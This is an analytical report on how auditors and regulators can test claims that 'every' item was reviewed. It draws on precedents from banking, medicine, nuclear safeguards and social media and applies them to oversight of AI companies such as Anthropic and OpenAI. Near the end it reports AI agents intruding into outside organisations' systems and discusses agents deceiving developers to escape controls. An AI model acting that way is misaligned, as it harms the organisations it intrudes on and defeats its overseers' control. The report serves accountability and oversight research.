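METR (2026) stated the terms of the September test at the top of its summary, as it did for the other tests. Every auditor should do this, because a favorable statement is weaker evidence if the company had the right to edit it.

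The October arrangement looks closest to AAL-2 by Brundage and colleagues' criteria. The four projects in the table examined the models' abilities and risks, not whether staff had reviewed every item. METR's inside team may examine such questions later. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should verify a company's "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's statement about human review of vulnerability reports would be a good place to start, because only internal records can show whether it is true.

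### Clean opinions at Facebook

Years of outside assessment didn't prevent a serious failure at Facebook. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others have it. The settlement order required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, subject to the FTC's approval.

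PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 11, 2017, and concluded that they had operated with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. During that period, in December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had received Facebook users' data harvested by a researcher's quiz app. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people were affected. Most had never used the app but had a friend who had.

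PwC's opinion was compatible with the leak because the order called for an assessment of the privacy program as a whole, not of whether Facebook had respected every user's choices. Facebook also designed the controls that PwC assessed. In a 2018 analysis of such orders, the lawyer Megan Gray argued that the assessments were much weaker than the word "audit" implies, because assessors could rely on what a company's managers told them. PwC could instead have picked a few hundred app developers, asked what data they held, and traced it back to the users' permissions. That test would have started with evidence from outside Facebook, and it might have exposed how much information apps were collecting about people who had never installed them.

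The assessments did turn up one warning. In November 2018, *The New York Times* reported that PwC had examined two of Facebook's partnerships with device makers in 2013 and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether the partners followed its data policies. The published copy of the assessment left this finding out, so the public didn't learn of it for five years. An auditor's access does outsiders little good if the exceptions it finds aren't published.

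These assessments ran for years, like an AAL-3 audit, but relied on the company's own account, which is closer to AAL-1. PwC had needed the FTC's approval from the start, but that didn't prevent this reliance. The FTC addressed the problem in a new order, announced in 2019, which requires the assessor to gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say. The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor and lets the FTC remove an assessor.

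### Who pays, who chooses and what stays secret

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. It can also hire several auditors and publish only the most favorable report. If each of three auditors independently has a 30% chance of missing a problem, the chance that at least one will give the company a clean report is 66%. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

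METR already meets that last condition in part. It is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses significant amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses and depends on them for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good working relationships had affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

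SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because its staff is too small, some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR disclosed the social ties and said that it shares a research center with some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Staff size matters less for checking a universal claim than for making a broad judgment about risk, because a few people with complete records can match hundreds of thousands of letters by computer.

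The more serious problem is that a company can withdraw access, and it has most reason to do so when auditors are about to find an exception. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has set a December 15 target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. In the meantime, a contract could require both sides to announce an early end to the audit. The spring pilot had no such rule, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left without the public knowing.

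Companies reply that outsiders with deep access are a security risk. Anthropic says that some of its safety-related information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, and METR has had security incidents of its own. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) warns its staff that even a calendar entry, or admitting that they don't have access to something, can leak information. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

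Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic was taking in $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a $5 million audit would use about 39 minutes of its revenue. It may be harder to spare employees' time to answer the auditors' questions. Even the cheapest of these audits could be too expensive for the letter company, which would do better to promise less and pay an accountant to match its bills with its approvals.

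## How regulators check claims about "all" in other industries

Regulators in other industries have tested claims about "all" for decades. They have had to decide how fast a person can review items, who counts them, and how to find any missing from the count. AI companies could borrow ideas from their rules for smear tests, injectable medicines, bank payments, nuclear material and social media, though these rules also contain some serious mistakes.

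### Smear tests: a daily limit for each reviewer

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells that a trained screener examines under a microscope for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, so a hurried screener can pass an abnormal one without anybody noticing for years. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked technicians who were paid by the slide were missing cancers at some American laboratories. Congress passed a stricter laboratory law the next year.

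The regulation that followed, 42 CFR 493.1274, bars anyone from screening more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Roberson (2012), in comments to a federal advisory committee, quotes the regulation's description of 100 as an "absolute maximum" and not a performance target. A screener who examines 100 slides in an eight-hour day has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. The limit falls in proportion for shorter shifts, so a screener who works four hours may examine 50 slides.

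Because the limit is set by law, an inspector can apply the capacity formula without having to decide how long a proper look takes. Dividing a laboratory's daily slides by 100 gives the smallest staff that could have screened them legally. Under the same limit, the hospital-letter company would need at least 94 doctors for its 9,400 letters a day.

Each screener also has a personal limit, which a supervisor sets and reassesses at least every six months. The supervisor bases it partly on a second look at 10% or more of the cases that the screener called negative. This is an elusion sample, because nobody would otherwise look at those slides again. The laboratory must choose some cases at random, include patients at higher risk of cancer, and finish the second look before it reports the results.

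A 10% check is better at exposing careless screeners than at protecting each patient. If a laboratory's negatives include 20 abnormal slides, a random tenth will contain about two of them, with a 12% chance of containing none. The regulation therefore also requires a laboratory that finds cancer or a high-grade abnormality in a patient's smear to re-examine any negative smears it still has from her previous five years. The letter company could similarly reread a patient's earlier letters whenever it confirms a serious error.

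Federal rules also require screeners to pass a yearly test on slides whose correct diagnoses are known. The slides work like planted faults, except that screeners know they are being tested, which may raise their scores.

A lost slide is usually noticed because a doctor is waiting for the result. The workload records are easier to get wrong, since a screener with two jobs can exceed the limit if neither laboratory asks about the other job. Inspectors who visited two laboratories in 2024 found that neither had adequate written procedures for reducing the limit on short shifts. One also lacked procedures for recording how many slides people examined and how long they took. AI companies that hire reviewers through several contractors would also have difficulty tracking each reviewer's total workload.

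Roberson pointed out that the limit predates automated screening. Some devices now select parts of a slide for a person to examine. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at those parts and finds nothing abnormal, and as one and a half if the screener must then examine all of it. A person could therefore screen 200 slides a day if none needed a full examination, or 142 if a fifth did. An AI company whose reviewers read only the passages that software highlights could likewise count those reviews as partial rather than full.

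States can set stricter limits. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a limit of 80 gynecologic slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or six minutes per slide over eight hours. The limit would also apply to pathologists who examine slides that nobody has screened. An earlier proposal by the Wadsworth Center (2016) counted second examinations toward the workload of the person doing them, so a laboratory couldn't add them to a full day's work.

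### Injectable medicines: inspect every vial, then sample

A speck of glass in an injection can harm a patient, so manufacturers inspect every container. Under USP's *Visible Particulates in Injections*, part of the American standards for medicines, an inspector swirls the container and looks at it for about five seconds against a black background and about five against a white one. At that rate, one person could inspect 360 vials an hour and would need 278 hours for a batch of 100,000.

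After inspecting the whole batch, the manufacturer tests a random sample. For a batch of 100,000 vials, the sampling table that USP specifies requires a sample of 500, and the batch passes if no more than seven contain visible particles. The plan's "acceptable quality limit" is 0.65%, and a batch with exactly that rate, or 650 contaminated vials, would pass about 98% of the time. If the sample has seven contaminated vials, the batch's true rate could be as high as about 2.6% at 95% confidence.

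The rules therefore require manufacturers to inspect every vial, but the batch has to be only "essentially free" of visible particles. According to a presentation by the PDA (2024), an association for makers of injectable medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this to mean in draft guidance that any particles left at release should be so close to the limit of visibility that inspectors would probably miss them. European and Japanese standards contain similar qualifications, according to Shabushnig (2022).

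AI companies could make the same distinction by promising that a doctor reads every letter and publishing the error rate they tolerate after that review. "Essentially free" is a more useful hedge than Anthropic's "generally" because it comes with a sampling plan. But 0.65% would be a poor standard for the reviews themselves, because the letter company could skip about 1,300 of June's 206,400 letters and still say that it reviewed "essentially" all of them.

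FDA rules also require manufacturers to check for completeness by comparing the amount of product they made with the amount they should have made, and to investigate unexplained differences. If a machine filled 100,000 vials, the accepted, rejected, broken and sampled vials should add up to 100,000. The letter company could similarly count drafts as the software generates them, then account for each as approved, rejected, discarded or still waiting.

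The sample taken after inspection tests the inspectors, since any contaminated vial in it is one they passed. The manufacturer draws the sample, which makes the test less independent. Shabushnig adds that inspectors need periodic requalification under realistic conditions, including fatigue. FDA's nonbinding draft *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) suggests stricter sampling for higher-risk products, according to RAPS's *FDA addresses establishment of inspection programs*. By the same reasoning, letters that change a drug dose should be tested more strictly than letters about parking.

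### Bank payments: the 92% that TD Bank didn't monitor

American law requires banks to have a program for detecting money laundering that suits their risks, but it doesn't require staff to look at every payment. Software typically screens transactions, and staff investigate the ones it flags. A bank can investigate every alert and still miss most suspicious payments if the software never screens them.

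That is close to what happened at TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in October 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank deliberately excluded whole types of transaction from its automatic monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the electronic network that carries payroll and bills. From January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

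The motive was partly cost. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* says the bank postponed and canceled improvements under what it called a "flat cost paradigm". Branch employees could have listed suspicious activity separately, but Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) says the bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. An auditor who compared the software's alerts with the branches' reports would have found both incomplete.

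Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees. That is about 0.004% of the $18.3 trillion in unmonitored payments, so a random sample of those payments would probably have contained none of theirs. But the monitoring gap was enormous, and a checker could have found it without knowing anything about money laundering, by comparing the total for each type of payment in the bank's ledgers with the total that entered the monitoring software. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar gap by mistake, whereas TD Bank chose which payments to exclude.

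TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case. Penalties from other agencies brought the total to about $3 billion, according to Rev's transcript of the attorney general's remarks, *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. The bank also accepted an independent monitor and, as Axios reported, a $434 billion cap on the total assets of its US banks. A cap on growth may be a better incentive than a fine, because it keeps costing the company money. A regulator could similarly cap an AI company's number of users until the company showed that its monitoring covered them all.

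New York tries to catch such gaps by making a named person answer for them. *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, a section of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires covered banks to submit a signed board resolution or a senior officer's finding by April 15 each year. According to the analytics firm CRISIL's summary of the form, the signatories certify that they reviewed the necessary documents, took all steps needed to confirm that the monitoring program complies, and believe that it does "to the best of their knowledge". TD Bank has a national charter, so its guilty plea isn't evidence that the New York rule failed.

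The most useful part of the New York rule for AI is the work that supports the signature. Banks have to identify all the data sources that contain relevant transactions and check that complete data from those sources reach the monitoring system. An AI company could similarly list every route to its models. An executive who had to sign that list every year would have a strong reason to ask what was missing.

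New York's regulator first proposed that an officer certify compliance outright, then softened this to a statement of the steps taken and what the signatory knew. The change is fair to an officer whom employees deceived, but it also partly protects one who didn't want to know. Lawyers writing in Westlaw Journal still warned that signatories could face regulatory penalties or criminal liability if regulators found the controls lacking.

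### Nuclear material: correct is not the same as complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they can count and measure. They also seal containers and install cameras. These methods can show that a declaration is correct, but provide little evidence about material the state left out.

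In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had built a secret nuclear program alongside its declared one. The next year, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once. Inspectors found the omission by comparing the declaration with physical traces, before they had seen any undeclared material.

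In March 1995, the agency's governing board concluded that inspectors should verify both the "correctness and completeness" of declarations (quoted in IAEA, 2013). The agency already had the legal authority for some of the measures this required. Others needed new authority, so in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

According to the IAEA, the protocol requires a state to describe all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle, give inspectors broader access, and let them use more advanced techniques. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The state may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. AI companies that object to audits for reasons of secrecy could adopt the same compromise.

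The wording of the IAEA's conclusion depends on this access. If a state has a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the agency can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. If the state has both and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 181 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2023 and 136 of them also had the protocol, so the agency couldn't use the broader wording for the other 45. An auditor who sees only the letter company's log should likewise write "every logged letter".

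Inspectors rarely visit to look for undeclared activities. In 2014 they carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks but used their extra access under the protocol 78 times (IAEA, 2015). They also rely on satellite images, trade data and swabs that can detect tiny particles of uranium. Computing bills and network logs could serve a similar purpose for AI, although a company can delete digital records more easily than a state can clean every surface of a building.

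The IAEA can't fine a government that lies, but it can report the violation to the United Nations Security Council, where permanent members can veto action. Even a good test of completeness is of limited use when the inspected party can leave, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

### Social media: a public record of each decision

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses a problem much like that of AI companies, since platforms make millions of decisions a day, many of them by software. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it generally has to send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. The platform must also submit the statement to a public database without undue delay. If the user appeals, the platform must decide under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis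 of automated means". This wording requires human involvement in every appeal but does not require a person to make each decision alone.

Outsiders can count the statements in the database and compare them with the totals in platforms' own transparency reports. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that eight social networks submitted during the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, submitted about 466,400 and marked every one as involving no automation. In its own report, which covered a partly overlapping period, X attributed 36.5% of its actions against content and 74.3% of its actions against accounts to automated means.

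X's claim that all its decisions were manual was arithmetically possible. Its statements averaged about 4,700 a day, which 26 reviewers could handle at two minutes each, so comparing volume with capacity would not have caught the problem. The claim became implausible only because X had described its work differently elsewhere. Every statement also dated the decision to the day the content was created, and 99.8% gave the content type as "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images.

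The difference in volume is harder to interpret. X reported 2.05 million actions in 54 days, far more than the number of statements it filed in 100 days. But 1.89 million of those actions were against accounts for manipulation and spam, and the DSA doesn't require statements about "deceptive high-volume commercial content". If the exemption covered all of those accounts, only about 160,000 actions needed statements. The exemption could also account for most of the automated actions. But it doesn't explain the roughly 20,000 automated actions against posts well, because X reported that its actions against posts mostly concerned violent speech, abuse and harassment.

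The EU later introduced standard templates for the reports, which made comparisons easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) uses these templates to compare the two sources for July to December 2025. The table shows decisions platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service.

| Platform | Public database | Platform's own report | Database as share of report |
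|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 107% |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 3% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 0.6% |
| X | None | 20.87 million | 0% |

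X filed only about 220,000 statements of any kind in those six months, and it filed none on 52 of the 184 days. It again marked nearly all of them as manual. In its own report, it counted 388,095 actions that followed notices of illegal content. Even if every statement it filed belonged to one of those actions, about 168,000 of the actions would have had no statement.

Trujillo and colleagues caution that platforms may count actions differently in the two sources, and that the spam exemption could explain part of the shortfall at YouTube and Snapchat as well as X. Comparing the two sources can't show which is right or reveal an action missing from both.

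Facebook and Instagram did not mark a single statement as fully automated, although Meta, which owns both, reported that software removed most of the offending content by itself. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have avoided the label because people check the software's accuracy, but they disagree with that reading because nobody is involved in the individual decision. An AI company could stretch "human-reviewed" in the same way by counting the engineers who test its model.

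The newer reports also show that a high accuracy figure can hide missed violations. YouTube stated that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate, but gave its recall, the share of violations it catches, as 0.15%. Taken literally, that recall means the software caught about one violation in 670. Software can miss most violations and still be highly accurate when almost all content is harmless. YouTube may have calculated this recall in an unusual way, because it reported a recall of nearly 100% for ads.

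### What the yearly platform audits tested

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to commission and pay for an independent audit each year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found large differences in how they carried out their transparency duties. Platforms also help define what counts as compliance. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025), X is responsible for developing benchmarks where the law needs interpretation, and confirming receipt of a user's notice within seven days counts as "without undue delay".

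BDO audited X for the period from August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and gave it a "Positive" conclusion on submitting statements to the database. X told the auditors that a scheduled program updated the database every hour. The auditors inspected the program's settings and some of the statements, and concluded that X had submitted its decisions without undue delay. The 2026 study covers a period starting July 1, 2025, the day after the audit period ended, and finds a median delay of 30.9 days.

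The periods don't overlap, so the program may have worked until June 30 and then failed. But the published steps have a gap regardless of the dates. The auditors started from the program and the statements, and the report describes no count of how many of X's moderation decisions lacked a statement. In accounting terms, they tested occurrence but not completeness. They should also have questioned the statements' odd descriptions, since researchers had already published the figures from 2023.

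For appeals, BDO inspected records from X's complaint system and reported that a qualified staff member had made each decision. This is the audit's closest test of a claim that a person reviews every output. However, X redacted the description of those records in the published report, so readers can't tell how many BDO examined or calculate an upper bound on the exceptions.

Some conclusions were not based on any cases. Platforms have to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and BDO determined that X had made no such suspensions in the period. With "no population to test", BDO checked that X had a procedure and concluded "Positive with comments". Zero suspensions on a platform with tens of millions of European users needs more investigation than that, because X may have suspended the offenders under its own rules and counted them elsewhere, or it may have failed to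 suspend people it should have.

X's overall audit result was "Negative" because its auditor, BDO, said it couldn't obtain enough evidence to judge compliance with ten obligations that the European Commission was investigating, not because BDO had found a serious failure. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had been willing to criticize the platform on obligations under investigation. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

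Across all the platforms, KPMG (2026) found that "Positive" conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while "Negative" ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions in the second round, one positive, and one positive with comments. Both results hold because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. That rule suits universal claims, and an AI audit could adopt it, provided the auditor also explains whether a negative conclusion reflects a real exception or a lack of evidence.

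### The five systems compared

Only the smear rules limit how many items a person may review in a day, and the IAEA has the most freedom to choose what it inspects. The last column lists the main penalties for misreporting or for the failures it conceals, excluding penalties under advertising and securities law.

| System | Who knows the volume? | Who draws the sample? | Is workload capped? | What can a false statement cost? |
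|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smear tests | The laboratory, while doctors and patients expect a result for each test | The laboratory, partly at random | Yes, at 100 slides per person in 24 hours | Fines, loss of the laboratory's certificate, or prison for intentional violations |
| Injectable medicines | The manufacturer, which has to reconcile its counts | The manufacturer; the FDA can inspect its records | No, but each container gets about ten seconds | Recall, seizure of the product, or prosecution |
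| Bank payments | The bank, from its ledgers | The bank's own testers and government examiners | No | For TD Bank's failures, about $3 billion and a cap on assets |
| Nuclear material | The state; the IAEA looks for signs of more | The IAEA | No | A report to the Security Council, but no fine |
| Social media decisions | The platform; anyone can count the statements it files | An auditor the platform pays; researchers can study the whole database | No | Up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue for breaking the DSA |

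## Legal penalties when "all" turns out to be false

No American law caps how many AI outputs a person may approve in a day, the way the smear rules cap slides. But the general laws against misleading customers and investors apply to a company that promises human review.

### How the FTC judges a claim

The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency doesn't have to prove that the claim actually misled anyone or that the company meant to mislead.

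If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. If hospitals reasonably took "every output is human-reviewed" to mean all letters, the letter company couldn't defend the claim by explaining later that it meant only its main product. A footnote might not help either, because many readers see only the headline. However, the FTC ignores outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

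The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Even so, a regulator with limited staff would be unlikely to sue over a single unapproved letter. It would have a much stronger case if a route had let letters bypass the doctors for months.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, according to the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation (1984). Later evidence that the claim was true may persuade the agency not to sue, but it doesn't undo the violation. If the letter company began keeping approval records in March, those records couldn't justify an advertisement from January, even if doctors had approved every letter all along.

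An outsider can't refute a universal claim without finding an exception, but under this rule a regulator can ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of checking it. A wrong dose in a letter can injure a patient, and matching bills with approvals costs little, so the letter company should need a full count, not just a sample with no exceptions.

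A hospital that repeats a vendor's promise that every output is human-reviewed needs evidence too. *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026) warns companies against treating a vendor's marketing as proof. It also describes the FTC's case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was about 53% accurate. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

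"Every output is reviewed" gives a regulator much more to work with than "we take safety seriously," because each output either was reviewed or wasn't. No particular record would disprove the claim about safety, and after a serious accident the company could still point to its safety budget. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions and obvious exaggerations alone, but vague wording isn't complete protection. The agency once rejected the argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was harmless puffery, because the phrase lent credence to the seller's other exaggerated claims.

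### Uber, Pieces and Presto

In November 2014, news reports described an internal Uber tool called "God View" that displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded that access to riders' and drivers' accounts was being "closely monitored and audited by data security specialists on an ongoing basis". The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* alleged otherwise. According to the complaint, Uber built monitoring software that December but did not design or staff it to review access by thousands of workers, and stopped using it around August 2015. For about the next six months, Uber only monitored access to the accounts of certain high-profile users, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague. Until May 2016, it also failed to follow up promptly on automated alerts.

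The words "on an ongoing basis" made Uber's claim easy to test. A gap of several months makes it false, however good the monitoring was before and after. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the list of monitored accounts with the number of users.

Uber settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Uber said at the time that the practices were old and that it had since strengthened its protections. The FTC (2017) announced terms that forbade Uber to misrepresent how it monitors access and required outside audits every two years for 20 years. The agency toughened the settlement the next year, after learning that Uber had concealed a 2016 data breach while under investigation. The revised order still imposed no fine, according to LexBlog.

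The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but breaking an FTC order is far more expensive. At the rates the FTC (2018) quoted, Uber could have been fined up to $41,484 for each violation of its order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken its 2012 privacy order.

Texas's case against Pieces Technologies concerned an error rate. Pieces sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need to know how a critical error differs from a severe one. The state's attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", which is weaker than a finding that they were false.

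Texas and Pieces Technologies settled in September 2024 without a financial penalty. Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its stated rate was accurate. By the rule of three, supporting a severe error rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors, checked by readers who would recognize one. A company that advertises such a rate should be able to produce a test of that size.

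Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders, claimed the opposite of human review. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the system eliminated "human order taking". The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that people, mostly in the Philippines and India, had entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology. A later version still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

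Presto had also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, counting only interventions by restaurant staff and not those by its remote workers. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that even this narrower rate averaged 85% across restaurants using its own technology. An executive had warned in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

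The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances, its corrections and its cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC didn't have to prove intent, because negligence is enough under one of the provisions it applied.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may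 not mislead the public about whether they follow it.

SB 53 doesn't cover the letter company's advertisement. But the law could apply if a large developer wrote in its framework that staff review every alert from its biological safeguards, and then falsely said that staff were doing so.

SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. FTC law has no such exemption for honest mistakes. Whether or not SB 53 covers it, Anthropic's July statement that its earliest incidents dated to April shows how the two conditions differ. Anthropic itself later disclosed the January incident, which suggests good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on how well Anthropic had tested the AI agent's search before relying on it. A company that never checks whether its list is complete should have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

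Frontier developers must also report each "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody usually counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed materially greater catastrophic risk in doing so. A company could therefore truthfully say that it reported every critical safety incident while leaving out dozens of cases in which its agents escaped.

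New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements or missing reports.

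| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | Usually none for a first deceptive claim; over $50,000 for each later violation of an order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

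Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so court orders, bad publicity and lost customers are likely to matter more than fines.

### Who could discover an unreported incident

California's reporting deadline starts on the day the company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report until someone else finds one.

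Victims can sometimes detect an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. But neither of the organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed Claude's intrusion, and an incident confined to an AI company's own computers has no outside victim to notice it.

Employees are better placed to report violations. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they do, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't extend to contractors, such as those who rated Claude's answers on the platforms without biological filters. Embedded evaluators like METR may also come across incidents, though their agreements can limit what they publish.

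Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they can't check whether the company already has, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the state will publish only anonymized summaries. Outsiders therefore can't look for a known incident in the state's list, which is one of the best ways to test whether the list is complete. If the state confirmed whether a particular incident was on file, without giving details, it would restore that test with little risk to security.

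Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that a presidential task force responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by announcing an industry-wide mandate to report and fix problems immediately. Its value will also depend on whether anyone can find the incidents that companies leave out.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and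 changes to its models' design.

These demands are part of an investigation and don't establish that either company deceived anyone. The FTC is most likely to find universal claims in the marketing materials. It could then compare those claims with the incident records and ask what evidence the companies had when they made them.

Also on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages self-harm, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

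These suits depend less on a checkable promise. "Safe" could mean that ChatGPT never gives harmful advice, which a single conversation would refute, or that it is about as safe as other products, which would take a large comparison to test. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, and internal documents could show what it knew. The financial stakes may still be high. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

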